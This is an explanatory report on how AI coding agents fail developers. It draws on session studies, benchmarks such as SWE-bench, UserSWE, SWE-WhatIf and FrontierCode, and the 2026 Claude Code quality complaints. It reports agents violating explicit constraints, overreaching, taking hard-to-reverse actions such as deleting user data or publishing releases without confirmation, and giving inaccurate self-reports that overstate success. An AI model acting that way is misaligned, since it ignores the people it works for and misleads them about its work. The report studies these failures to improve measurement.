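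Hidden tests can also give inaccurate results for the code itself. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, whose 500 tasks had been checked by hand by engineers. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, a solution could pass only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", but that name wasn't in the task description. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions.

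OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives one reason for such flaws. The descriptions and tests come from people working together, "often through long back-and-forths", so they don't always make sense as a self-contained task. A developer using an agent can clear up unclear points in conversation, which the benchmark doesn't allow.

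### Finding failures in what developers write

Tang and colleagues identified failures from developers' reactions instead of tests. They studied 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Of these, 14,789 came from projects that saved their chats with a tool called SpecStory, and the other 5,785 came from an early version of a public collection that Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues describe in *SWE-chat* (2026). About 60% of the sessions took place in code editors and the rest on the command line, where developers type requests into a text window and often hand over larger jobs.

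An AI model read each session and listed 29,896 episodes in which a developer seemed to push back, with quotations as evidence. The model then checked whether the quotations supported each claim, and kept 16,118 episodes (54%). In many of the rejected episodes, it had flagged a fault in the agent's work although the developer hadn't complained. In others, it had recorded work as skipped when the agent may have done it without it appearing in the log.

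Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. They also checked 30 sessions for missed episodes and rated the coverage at 1.77 out of 2. Without the second filter, the study would have counted almost twice as many failures, many of them unsupported.

### Seven kinds of failure

The table lists the seven kinds of failure Tang and colleagues found. The shares total more than 100% because about 30% of episodes involved more than one kind. The last column follows from how hidden tests work and is not a result of the study.

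| Failure | Share of episodes | Example | Would hidden tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | The agent marks tasks as done without the approval the developer required | Rarely |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | The agent adds endless scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages | Only if the tests cover what the developer meant |
| Inaccurate self-report | 22.58% | The agent confirms that a feature is complete, and it fails when the developer tries it | No, because the tests ignore the report |
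| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The agent adds a test that expects the wrong year | Often |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blames outdated settings for errors in the current code | Only if the fix fails as a result |
| Overreach | 10.20% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape format, and the agent changes the format | Only if it breaks something the tests cover |
| Execution error | 2.87% | The agent types a command that doesn't work on the developer's system | Only if it stops the agent from finishing |

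The three most common failures are also hard to detect with hidden tests. In about three quarters of the constraint violations, the agent had clearly received the instruction but didn't follow it. In a smaller group, its usual way of working overrode what the developer wanted. For example, one developer asked for a minimal script, and the agent added checks for data already known to be valid. The developer had ruled out those checks, though another reviewer might have called them an improvement.

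Developers sometimes contributed to the misunderstandings. In 44% of the cases where an agent misread a developer's intent, the developer had left something important out of the request, and the agent filled the gap with a plausible guess.

The kinds of failure also overlap. In 28% of the inaccurate self-reports, the agent had also broken a constraint, often by claiming to have met a condition when it hadn't.

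Constraint violations made up 49% of the episodes on the command line but 32% of those in code editors. Faulty implementations were more common in editors (23%) than on the command line (8%). Developers on the command line often give an agent more to do at once, so it has more opportunities to break an instruction while nobody is watching. But the two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so this comparison can't show that the way of working caused the difference.

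### What the failures cost

In 90.50% of the episodes, the failure made extra work for the developer and reduced their trust but did not damage the software or its surroundings. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as code that no longer ran. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

In one of those 11 episodes, a developer wanted help with a login system, and the agent's changes to its cloud settings destroyed existing user data. After the developer complained, the agent's next changes would have deleted the data again. Other agents published a release without confirmation or deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. Nine of the 11 episodes affected the wider project or an outside service, where a developer can't simply undo an edit.

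The severity labels that the AI gave the episodes matched the experts' only 64% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a different AI model, which labelled 500 of the sessions, also rarely rated the damage as hard to reverse.

The outcome of the problem can be seen in the logs for only 1,504 episodes (9.33%). The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.49% of these, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%.

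The researchers counted an episode only if the developer had pushed back, so mistakes that an agent caught first are usually missing from the data. The data therefore don't show that agents almost never notice their own mistakes. Takeovers that developers didn't mention are missing too. Even so, developers took over more often after overreach, in 13% of the cases with a known ending. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than explaining which changes to reverse.

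### Fewer failures, but a different mix

Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per user message fell, with a fitted trend of about ten fewer failures per 100 messages over a year. Constraint violations and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of failures, while the share of faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach shrank.

Constraint violations, where the agent doesn't do as it was told, can make up a growing share of failures even as they become less frequent. Suppose failures fall from 12 to 6 per 100 messages, while the share that are constraint violations rises from 30% to 45%. Violations then fall from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 messages.

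The evidence of a rise is stronger for constraint violations than for inaccurate self-reports. The share of constraint violations increased significantly both in editors and on the command line. The share of inaccurate self-reports also increased in both, but the rise was statistically significant only in the combined data. Inaccurate self-reports are more common on the command line (27% of episodes) than in editors (20%), and command-line sessions became more common over time, so part of the overall rise in these reports may come from that shift.

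That change could also explain some of the fall in the failure rate. Editors had about 13 episodes per 100 messages, while the command line had 5. Moving every session from editors to the command line would have cut the rate by more than half, even if no agent had improved.

Still, the shift in the mix of failures is a problem for anyone who relies on hidden tests, because they are best at detecting faulty code, which makes up a shrinking share of developers' complaints. Within sessions, constraint violations also occurred alongside faulty code less often than chance would predict, which suggests that the abilities to write working code and to follow instructions are partly separate.

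Failures also tend to recur in the same project. The chance of a failure in a session was 52% if the previous session had at least one and 34% if it had none. A developer therefore has good reason to be more careful after a bad session. Some projects are harder for agents and some developers complain more readily, so the difference doesn't show that one failure leads to another.

### How often developers push back

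SWE-chat has grown since Tang and colleagues used it, and by September 2026 it contained almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. Developers had kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote and deleted about 30%. The agents had rewritten most of the rest.

The lower figure of 44% that Tang and colleagues cite comes from the first release, in April 2026. Better agents may explain some of the increase, but the collection also grew to cover more than three times as many projects, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

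Developers pushed back on Claude Code's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. More questions might have prevented some of the misunderstandings that began with an incomplete request, but each would also have taken some of the developer's time.

Despite this friction, most sessions went reasonably well. An AI judge rated 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success. Someone who looked only at the results would miss much of the work developers did to get them.

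Baumann and colleagues counted every message that corrected or redirected the agent, including those that supplied information the developer had left out, so the pushback figure does not mean that the agent failed in almost half of its turns. Tang and colleagues required evidence that the agent had gone wrong and counted a series of complaints about one problem as a single episode, which is probably why they found only about five episodes per 100 messages on the command line.

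Developers can't correct flaws they don't notice, so the code they keep isn't always good. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code, and developers kept a larger share of its work than in sessions where they also wrote code themselves. But an automated scanner found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in this code as in code written by people.

SWE-chat probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because a session may never reach the collection if the developer abandons all the work from it. About 16% of the sessions come from a single project, run by the company that makes the logging tool.

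### What false reports look like

Yang and colleagues, who found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of agents' reports, also studied what kinds of claims these were. For this part, they used cases from Tang and colleagues' list in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem. They classified 339 claims:

- 69.3% overstated success, for example by announcing that work was complete when part of it was missing.
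- 13.3% misreported an action, a number or the result of a check.
- 12.4% gave an incorrect technical rule or an explanation that the evidence didn't support.
- 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong thing, such as a different version of the software.

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fell into two categories.

Many of these reports described work the agent had actually done. One agent, asked to resolve conflicts in a proposed code change, combined the two versions, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the conflicts were still there when the user looked. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should now start normally, but the plugin froze the next time the user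 tried it.

In both cases, the tests really had passed. Passing tests are therefore weak evidence that a report is true, because the report may claim something the tests didn't cover.

Sorting out a false report took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes. These times don't include the time users spent reading, thinking and running their own checks between messages.

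Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions. Some users were probably annoyed that the software still didn't work, regardless of what the agent had reported.

The three studies share data, so they support one another less than they seem to. Tang and colleagues used part of SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues used both SWE-chat and Tang and colleagues' labels. The 37% figure is more independent, since it comes from a separate random sample of sessions. It also suggests that many false claims go unchallenged. Tang and colleagues counted inaccurate self-reports only when a developer had objected to them, and found only about one for every six sessions.

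### Which habit guards against which failure?

Users' three main habits correspond fairly well to these failures, but the evidence that the failures caused the habits is uneven.

| Habit | Failure it guards against | What the evidence shows | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the work | False reports | False reports are common, and users have exposed them by trying the software | That most users who check do so because of earlier false reports |
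| Repeating rules and adding safeguards | Constraint violations | This is the most common failure in the logs, and most developers in one survey said they changed their rules to correct AI errors | That broken instructions, rather than other errors, led to the changes |
| Refusing to delegate | Overreach and actions that are hard to reverse | These failures happen, and developers take over more often after overreach | That users keep tasks for themselves because of them |

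The best-supported link is between false reports and checking, because Eric Roby and Adam Taylor both describe changing how they check after catching a false report. In the logs, users often discovered a false claim by running the software again. But people also check for faulty code.

Developers may repeat rules more forcefully because agents violate them. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them to stop and had complained repeatedly. However, nobody has matched these episodes with changes to the same developers' rules files.

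The explanation for refusing to delegate is the most speculative. Damage that was hard to reverse occurred about once in 1,900 sessions, so few of the developers who keep deployment for themselves can have started doing so after an accident of their own. They may have heard about someone else's, or may be thinking about what they could lose. At that rate, an accident that loses a week of work averages little more than a minute per session, but if it destroys customers' data, no amount of saved time may justify the risk.

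The damage may also be rare partly because of these refusals. An agent can't destroy a live database it has no access to, and the logs don't show how often agents had access to anything so valuable. We therefore can't assume the rate would stay low if developers delegated everything.

When an agent misreads their intent, the second most common failure, many users steer it as it works, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three habits. They can't write a rule about a preference they haven't put into words and may not recognise until they see the wrong result. The most common type of user in SWE-chat had a stable goal and made a series of precise corrections. Users also often interrupted just after the agent had finished a plan, before it changed any code.

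### Benchmarks with simulated users

Some newer benchmarks put a user back into the task. An AI model usually simulates this user because real developers are expensive and would not behave the same way with every agent.

UserSWE consists of 72 bug-fixing tasks from 42 projects. The simulated user reveals information gradually, and the benchmark runs its tests after every turn. Agents have up to five turns to fix one bug or eight to fix two related ones.

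Wu and colleagues analysed 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant to make the benchmark's simulated users more realistic. Of the sessions that changed code, only 19% began with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. In 53%, the developer described the problem clearly but did not suggest a cause. In others, the developer was vague or guessed wrong. The simulated users switch between these styles about as often as the real ones did.

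The best agent depended on the number of turns in the conversation. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, with 31.9%, while GPT-6 Astra solved only 12.5%. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra led with 81.9%, but two other agents had each solved 80.6%, a difference of one task out of 72.

UserSWE also gives a score that rewards finishing early. An agent that solves a task after *k* turns, with a limit of *K*, receives

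(*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*

points, and an agent that never solves it receives none. With a limit of five turns, success in the first turn earns 1 point and success in the third earns 0.6. (A turn in which the agent changes no code counts as half a turn, so asking a question is cheaper than making a failed attempt.) Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.640, although it led neither after the first turn nor after the eighth.

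UserSWE also replaced the changing user with one who was always clear and correct. Of the four agents tested this way, three did better and one did worse. A benchmark with an ideal user may therefore overstate how well some agents cope with real requests. But UserSWE still counts a task as solved when the code passes the tests. It measures how well an agent works with incomplete or mistaken information, but not whether the agent broke an instruction or gave a false report.

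In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded sessions. They couldn't just send the original messages to a new agent, because a complaint that the first agent saved its changes too early, for example, would make no sense to an agent that waited. Their system works out what the developer wanted, what counted as success and what prompted each request, then uses this to write new replies to whatever the new agent does.

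An agent's score depends on the share of the user's goals it meets and on how much help it needs, so corrections count against it, as they do in real work. The system multiplies the share of goals met by (*r* + 1) / (*s* + 1), where *r* is the number of messages the real user sent after the first request and *s* is the number the simulated user sent. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven further messages when the real user sent three, its score is 0.8 × 4/8, or 40%.

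The researchers tested whether the failures users had corrected affect the score. They told one agent to repeat actions the real user had objected to, and another to avoid them. The agent told to avoid them did better on 52 tasks and worse on 23, a clear difference. With three other kinds of simulated user, the differences between the two agents were too small to rule out chance.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

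SWE-WhatIf's simulated users write replies that are only moderately similar to those of the people they imitate. An AI judge rated the similarity at 53 out of 100 on average, and at 45 when the simulated user had to write three replies in a row. These scores are hard to interpret because real users might also word a reply differently a second time.

Users' own judgements are more informative. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to each provide one of their own sessions and read how a simulated version of them dealt with three other agents. Participants said 49% of the simulation's replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Some found the simulation too formal or too insistent.

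The simulated user's wording may matter less than its requests, which had more serious errors. In 52% of the replays examined, the simulated user requested extra work that the real one had never wanted. In 33%, it asked for something too early, and in 21% it left out a request that still applied. Unnecessary requests could make an agent appear to need more help than it did.

This kind of simulated user also can't object to new types of failure, because it ignores anything the recorded session has no evidence about. If the original agent never deleted a file without permission, the recording may not show how the developer would have reacted, so the simulated user might not criticise a new agent that does. Real users sometimes notice such failures.

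SWE-WhatIf ranked five models in the same order as Agent Arena, which bases its ranking on real users' sessions, except that the last two were swapped. This is encouraging, though five models are too few to show that simulated users can replace real ones. The comparison at least tests the simulation against people's actual experience, which few benchmarks do.

### Asking maintainers what they would accept

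FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainer would accept an agent's change. It uses the standards of experienced developers instead of a simulated user. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria for the first version (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

Some criteria are mandatory, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. In one task, agents had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was the same, but the change failed the maintainer's criteria because the two methods could produce different output if somebody later changed the function.

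FrontierCode can detect some failures that ordinary tests miss. It can check directly for overreach by limiting which files an agent changes and how many lines it adds. It also tests whether agents follow the project's guidelines and whether the tests they write fail on the original, faulty code.

FrontierCode 2.0 has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure these systems.

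FrontierCode captures only part of the user experience, though Cognition calls the new version its best attempt yet at evaluating it. In version 1.1, the agent worked alone on a single problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The maintainers set their standards in advance, so they can't change their minds, explain themselves better or lose patience.

None of these three benchmarks scores the truth of agents' reports separately. To test this, Yang and colleagues propose that an evaluator compare an accurate report on a finished piece of work with one that overstates the result and one that is too cautious. All three should receive the same score for the work but different scores for the report. The overly cautious version matters because an agent could avoid every false claim by reporting almost nothing, and the developer would then have to check everything.

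## Can user behaviour reveal how often an assistant fails?

Users' complaints and corrections can reveal that an assistant has got worse even when its maker's tests don't. They are a poorer guide to how often it fails, because users notice some failures more easily than others and change how they work after being let down. The dispute over Claude Code in early 2026 is a useful case because one team measured the decline it complained about, and Anthropic later published an explanation of what had gone wrong.

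### The Claude Code complaints

On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo complained on GitHub that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. She was senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she and her collaborator Ben Vanik had been using Claude Code to write low-level software such as graphics drivers. They had Claude analyse 6,852 of their session files, dating from 30 January to 1 April. Claude also wrote up the results, which Vanik published as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026).

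One measure came from a script that Vanik wrote to keep the agent from giving up early. When the agent stopped, the script searched its last message for dozens of phrases, such as "should I continue" and "not caused by my". If it found one, it made the agent continue. The script found no matches before 8 March and 173 over the next 17 days, about ten a day.

The jump from zero is hard to interpret, because Vanik added each phrase after an incident in which the agent had tried to stop. The analysis doesn't give the script's start date or mention a search of older sessions for the same phrases. If the script was written in March, it would show no hits for February, however often the agent gave up. Searching the old sessions for every phrase on the finished list would show whether the behaviour was new.

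The pair had also begun running more sessions at once, which gave the script more messages to search. This probably doesn't explain the jump. The percentages in the analysis imply that the agent made about 15,500 edits before 8 March and 14,900 in the 16 days starting then, so it did a similar amount of work in each period.

Other measures in Vanik's analysis adjust for the amount of work.

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
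|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 agent actions | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The first two rows describe what the agent did, so they don't depend on the users' patience. Interruptions also depend on how closely the two users were watching. All three measures could partly reflect a change in the work, because the pair expanded from two parts of one project to ten projects during this time. The earliest figures come from only about 1,200 edits.

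Some totals in the analysis are inconsistent. The script's hits total 149 by type but 176 by date. For February, the analysis lists 5,608 user prompts but only 1,498 requests to the model, although every prompt should lead to at least one request. The February records are therefore probably incomplete, and the claim that requests rose 80-fold in March is unreliable.

### Anthropic's first reply and its postmortem

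Vanik's analysis blamed a loss of "thinking", the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. Anthropic began hiding this text in early March, just as the problems seemed to get worse. The analysis also estimated that thinking was already about two thirds shorter by late February.

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April under the username bcherny. He said that hiding the thinking affected only the display, and that its absence from the saved sessions had probably skewed the analysis. He also said that the model had been setting its own thinking length since 9 February, and that the default effort setting had been medium since early March. He advised anyone who wanted more thinking to raise that setting.

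According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo replied that no effort setting had fixed the problem in her team's tests. Cherny also told users that he knew of no internal change that could have caused the decline.

Cherny soon found evidence of another problem in five transcripts from a different user. The effort setting had been high throughout, but the model had done no thinking on the turns where it made up facts, such as a software version. He suggested turning off the feature that let the model skip thinking. One user reported a huge improvement, but another soon had similar failures.

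On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which names three causes of what went wrong.

| Cause | Dates in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March–7 April | The model thought less about each task |
| Bug in sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March–10 April | The model kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive |
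| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16–20 April | Scores fell by 3% in one test |

The postmortem did not restore everyone's trust. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) describes one user who appreciated the explanation but doubted that Anthropic had fixed everything, and others who felt that the company had spent weeks blaming them for its own mistakes.

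### Which of the team's explanations held?

Laurenzo and Vanik were right that Claude Code had got worse and that less reasoning was part of the cause. Anthropic called the lower default effort "the wrong tradeoff", and the bug in idle sessions deleted reasoning the model still needed.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. The script's 173 hits came between 8 and 25 March, when only the first of the three causes, the lower effort setting, was active. If that setting caused the hits, raising it should have helped, but Laurenzo reported that it didn't. Interruptions almost doubled to 11.4 per 1,000 actions between 24 March and 1 April, which would fit the bug that appeared on 26 March.

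None of the three causes can explain the decline in February. The agent read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 the week after, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. The feature that let the model choose how long to think launched on 9 February and could be responsible, but the postmortem doesn't list it as a cause. The team's work may also have changed.

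The postmortem doesn't support the idea that hiding the thinking made the model worse. The team's main evidence for it was timing, but Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March and began hiding the thinking a day later, so timing alone couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

Vanik's analysis also suggested that Anthropic was rationing thinking when demand was high, but its figures are mixed. After 7 March, estimated thinking was about 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, the opposite of what users had suspected, although it was also short in the early evening. Anthropic denied that the changes were related to a shortage of computing power, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

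Outside tests didn't settle the question either. According to VentureBeat, the company BridgeMind posted on 12 April that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on the company's benchmark, and called the drop proof of a deliberate downgrade. None of the three faults was active that day, though BridgeMind may have run the test earlier.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort made the model slightly worse. The company judged that faster answers were worth the small drop in quality, and learned from complaints that many users disagreed.

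The idle-session bug was harder to find. It got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only after a user left a session idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard for staff to reproduce. One suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version.

But a case that was rare in testing was ordinary for some users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in sessions he has left idle than in new ones. He had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's postmortem.

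The instruction to write shorter messages passed several weeks of tests. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of tests while investigating the complaints.

Each fault affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked inconsistent, and at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation. It says users made the fixes possible by sending feedback or posting examples that others could reproduce. It now plans to have more of its staff use the public version and to release risky changes gradually.

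Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a similar episode from the year before, when bugs affected Claude in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

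Anthropic's tests missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day a routine change began sending more requests to the wrong servers, but the company didn't immediately link the complaints to the change.

### A decline that OpenAI couldn't confirm

Complaints don't always lead to a clear fault. In autumn 2025, more and more users reported that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had got worse. OpenAI assigned a team to investigate full-time, moved its staff to the same setup as customers and tested every version since 0.40. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no conclusive large problem that would explain a consistent decline.

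The investigation did find several small problems with Codex. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People had also connected Codex to more outside tools, and more of their sessions were long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, which made it less accurate. Some users may therefore have been right that their results had got worse, even if the model hadn't.

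OpenAI's investigation also missed a fault, which Fitch traced in January 2026 and describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Since 1 October, a security measure had been removing settings that some programs need to find fast mathematical software. When Codex ran these programs, they used slower methods without showing an error, and one of Fitch's tests took 11 times as long. The fault affected only certain setups and can't explain complaints from September, but it shows that users may be right about a problem even when an investigation finds no cause.

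Users can also become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on AI models that had not changed. Voters couldn't see the models' names. The paper attributes harsher judgments to rising standards. In ordinary use, a declining product and rising standards lead to the same complaints.

### From pushback to a failure rate

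A simple model shows what someone would need to know to turn pushback into a failure rate. Let *f* be the share of turns in which the assistant fails, *d* the chance that the user notices a failure, and *v* the chance that a user who notices it voices it. Let *a* be the false-alarm rate, the share of successful turns that draw pushback anyway, for instance because the user has changed their mind. Then

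pushback rate = *f* × *d* × *v* + (1 − *f*) × *a*.

Suppose users voice 70% of the failures they notice (*v* = 0.7) and push back on 5% of successful turns (*a* = 0.05). The table compares two imaginary assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate (*f*) | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of noticing a failure (*d*) | 80% | 40% |
| Pushback on failures | 0.20 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 11.2% | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 7% |
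| Pushback on successes | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% | 0.75 × 0.05 = 3.75% |
| **Total pushback rate** | **15.2%** | **10.75%** |
| Turns with a failure nobody notices | 4% | 15% |

Assistant B fails more often than Assistant A, but users push back less because its failures are harder to see. For example, A might write code that crashes, while B might write code that runs but gives slightly wrong answers. B also leaves almost four times as many unnoticed failures in its users' work.

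Anyone who knows the other three quantities can work backwards to the failure rate:

*f* = (pushback rate − *a*) / (*d* × *v* − *a*).

For B, this gives (0.1075 − 0.05) / (0.28 − 0.05) = 0.25, the correct answer. But an analyst who assumed that B's users notice 80% of failures, as A's users do, would estimate a failure rate of only 11%.

If failures were so hard to see that users noticed fewer than about 7% of them, *d* × *v* would be lower than *a*, and an assistant that failed more often would draw less pushback.

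The model also helps explain why companies can miss real faults. Suppose assistant A develops a fault like Anthropic's server bug, which affects 0.8% of its turns. If every affected turn failed, its pushback rate would rise from 15.2% to only about 15.5%. If the fault affected 16% of turns, the rate would rise to almost 22%, which is much easier to spot. The real increases would be smaller because some affected turns would still succeed.

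### How adaptation distorts the record

The habits people develop after losing trust change *d*, *v* and the mix of tasks, so they change the pushback rate even if the assistant stays the same.

The pushback rate rises when users check more carefully. If B's users began to notice 80% of its failures instead of 40%, the rate would rise from 10.75% to 17.75%. B would seem to have got much worse, even though only its users' alertness had changed. News of a fault could have the same effect, because people who read about it may start looking for problems.

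The pushback rate falls when users stop delegating hard tasks. Suppose an assistant fails at 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, and users give it equal numbers of both. Its failure rate is 25%. If users lose trust and do the hard tasks themselves, its failure rate falls to 10%. With A's values for the other quantities, pushback falls from about 18% to 10%. Pushback can also rise when an assistant improves, because users may give it harder work.

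An assistant also looks more reliable when users fix its errors without telling it. If A's users voiced only half as many of the failures they noticed, its pushback rate would fall from 15.2% to 9.6%. Tang and colleagues warn that silent correction hides some types of failure more than others. A developer may correct a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it, but has to tell the agent to stop breaking a rule. Faulty code therefore probably makes up a larger share of actual failures than of those in their data.

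Deleted code can reveal some silent repairs. Baumann and colleagues manually checked 100 cases in which people had deleted an agent's code, and in 92 of them the code did not reappear in any form in the saved version. But a deletion isn't always evidence of a failure, since the code may have been a temporary experiment.

Safeguards can move the evidence of failures from users' messages to the safeguards' own logs. Each time Vanik's script sent the agent back to work, he didn't have to type "keep going" himself, so there was less pushback for a researcher to count. His analysis therefore suggests monitoring how often such scripts are triggered across many users as an early warning.

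That could work, but the script searches for phrases that don't always indicate a failure. It counts "existing bug" as an excuse, although one commenter on Cherny's reply had seen Claude correctly identify bugs that were already there. The count would also fall if a new model gave up just as often but used different words.

Users who stop using an assistant leave no further record. Sessions in the SWE-chat collection have an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100, but a session may be missing if the developer abandoned all the work. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if each missing session scored zero, the average would be 65.9 if such sessions made up 10% of the total and 51.2 if they made up 30%.

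Users leaving can also be a sign that an assistant is failing. OpenAI's Codex team checked whether hourly user retention was linked to details such as the hardware that handled users' requests. The results gave some support to the team's tests of the older hardware, and the team then removed that hardware.

People also join, stay with and leave assistants for reasons other than how often they fail. Fortune (2026) reports that many people switched to Claude in spring 2026 after Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. In July, AMD announced that it would embed Claude across its engineering teams, but the same partnership also involved Anthropic using AMD's chips (Fortune, 2026), so the announcement is weak evidence that Laurenzo's team had regained its trust.

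### Why two pushback rates differ ninefold

Estimates also depend heavily on what researchers count. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 45.7% of Claude Code turns, while Tang and colleagues found 0.051 failure episodes per turn in command-line sessions. The first rate is about nine times the second, but the units differ because one episode can include several complaints.

About 70% of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat, where users pushed back in 41% of turns. The rate was slightly higher in the later release, so the newer data explain only a small part of the gap.

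Most of the gap probably comes from Baumann and colleagues' broader definition, which includes changes of direction such as "on second thought, skip the tests". In the model, this definition has a high false-alarm rate *a*. Tang and colleagues' second filter explains less of the gap, because without it their rate would have been about 0.096 episodes per turn, still far below 45.7%.

Baumann and colleagues' AI classifier matched human labels on whether a message was pushback in 79% of 100 test cases. An error rate of 21% across all turns would put the true rate of pushback at about 25% if every error was a false alarm, or about 67% if every error was a missed case. The classifier probably made both kinds of error, which would put the true rate closer to the published one.

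How often users push back also depends on the kind of work. Baumann and colleagues found pushback in 74% of prompts about the visible parts of websites and apps, where users can often see at once that something is wrong or not to their taste. A company that compared two agents without adjusting for the kind of work could favour the one that did less visual work.

Neither figure is a failure rate. The narrow count is better for finding out what goes wrong, and the broad one for measuring how much users steer the assistant. A company could use either to track changes over time, but only if it kept the same definition and classifier.

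### Making the measure usable

The most direct solution is for a company to select turns at random, whether or not the user complained, and have independent reviewers judge whether the agent failed.

Suppose reviewers audited 1,000 of assistant B's turns. They would expect to find about 250 failures and 750 successes, with user pushback on about 70 of the failures and 38 of the successes. They could then estimate that the assistant fails in 25% of turns, give or take about three percentage points, and that users push back on 28% of failures (*d* × *v*) and 5% of successes (*a*). The company could use these figures to interpret pushback in millions of other turns, as long as it repeated the audit when the product or its users changed.

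In 27% of Tang and colleagues' episodes, reviewers could tell from the conversation log that something had gone wrong, but not why. Tang and colleagues recommend also saving snapshots of the project so that reviewers can run the code.

Audits can't easily separate failures that users missed from those they noticed but didn't mention. Researchers could ask users or introduce known faults. If they planted 100 faults in assistant B's work and users noticed 40 but mentioned only 28, *d*, the share of faults noticed, would be 0.4, and *v*, the share of noticed faults mentioned, would be 0.7. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, because a test of obvious crashes would overestimate how many failures people notice.

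A company shouldn't secretly put faults into customers' work, but it could run such tests in practice projects with volunteers. It could also study its own accidents. After the 2025 server bug, for example, Anthropic could in principle have compared complaints about misrouted requests with complaints about other requests from the same days. This would have shown how much a real fault increases pushback, without causing further harm.

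Newcomers can distort trends in the yearly surveys, and following the same users over time would prevent this. Such tracking is feasible, since 78% of the people in SWE-chat contributed more than one session. Researchers would still have to find out why some users left and whether the rest had changed which tasks they delegated.

Gradual releases could help too. If a company gave a new version to a random half of its users, both halves would see the same news and have similar work. A difference in pushback would be better evidence that the failure rate had changed, unless the new version's failures were easier or harder to notice.

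### Privacy and consent

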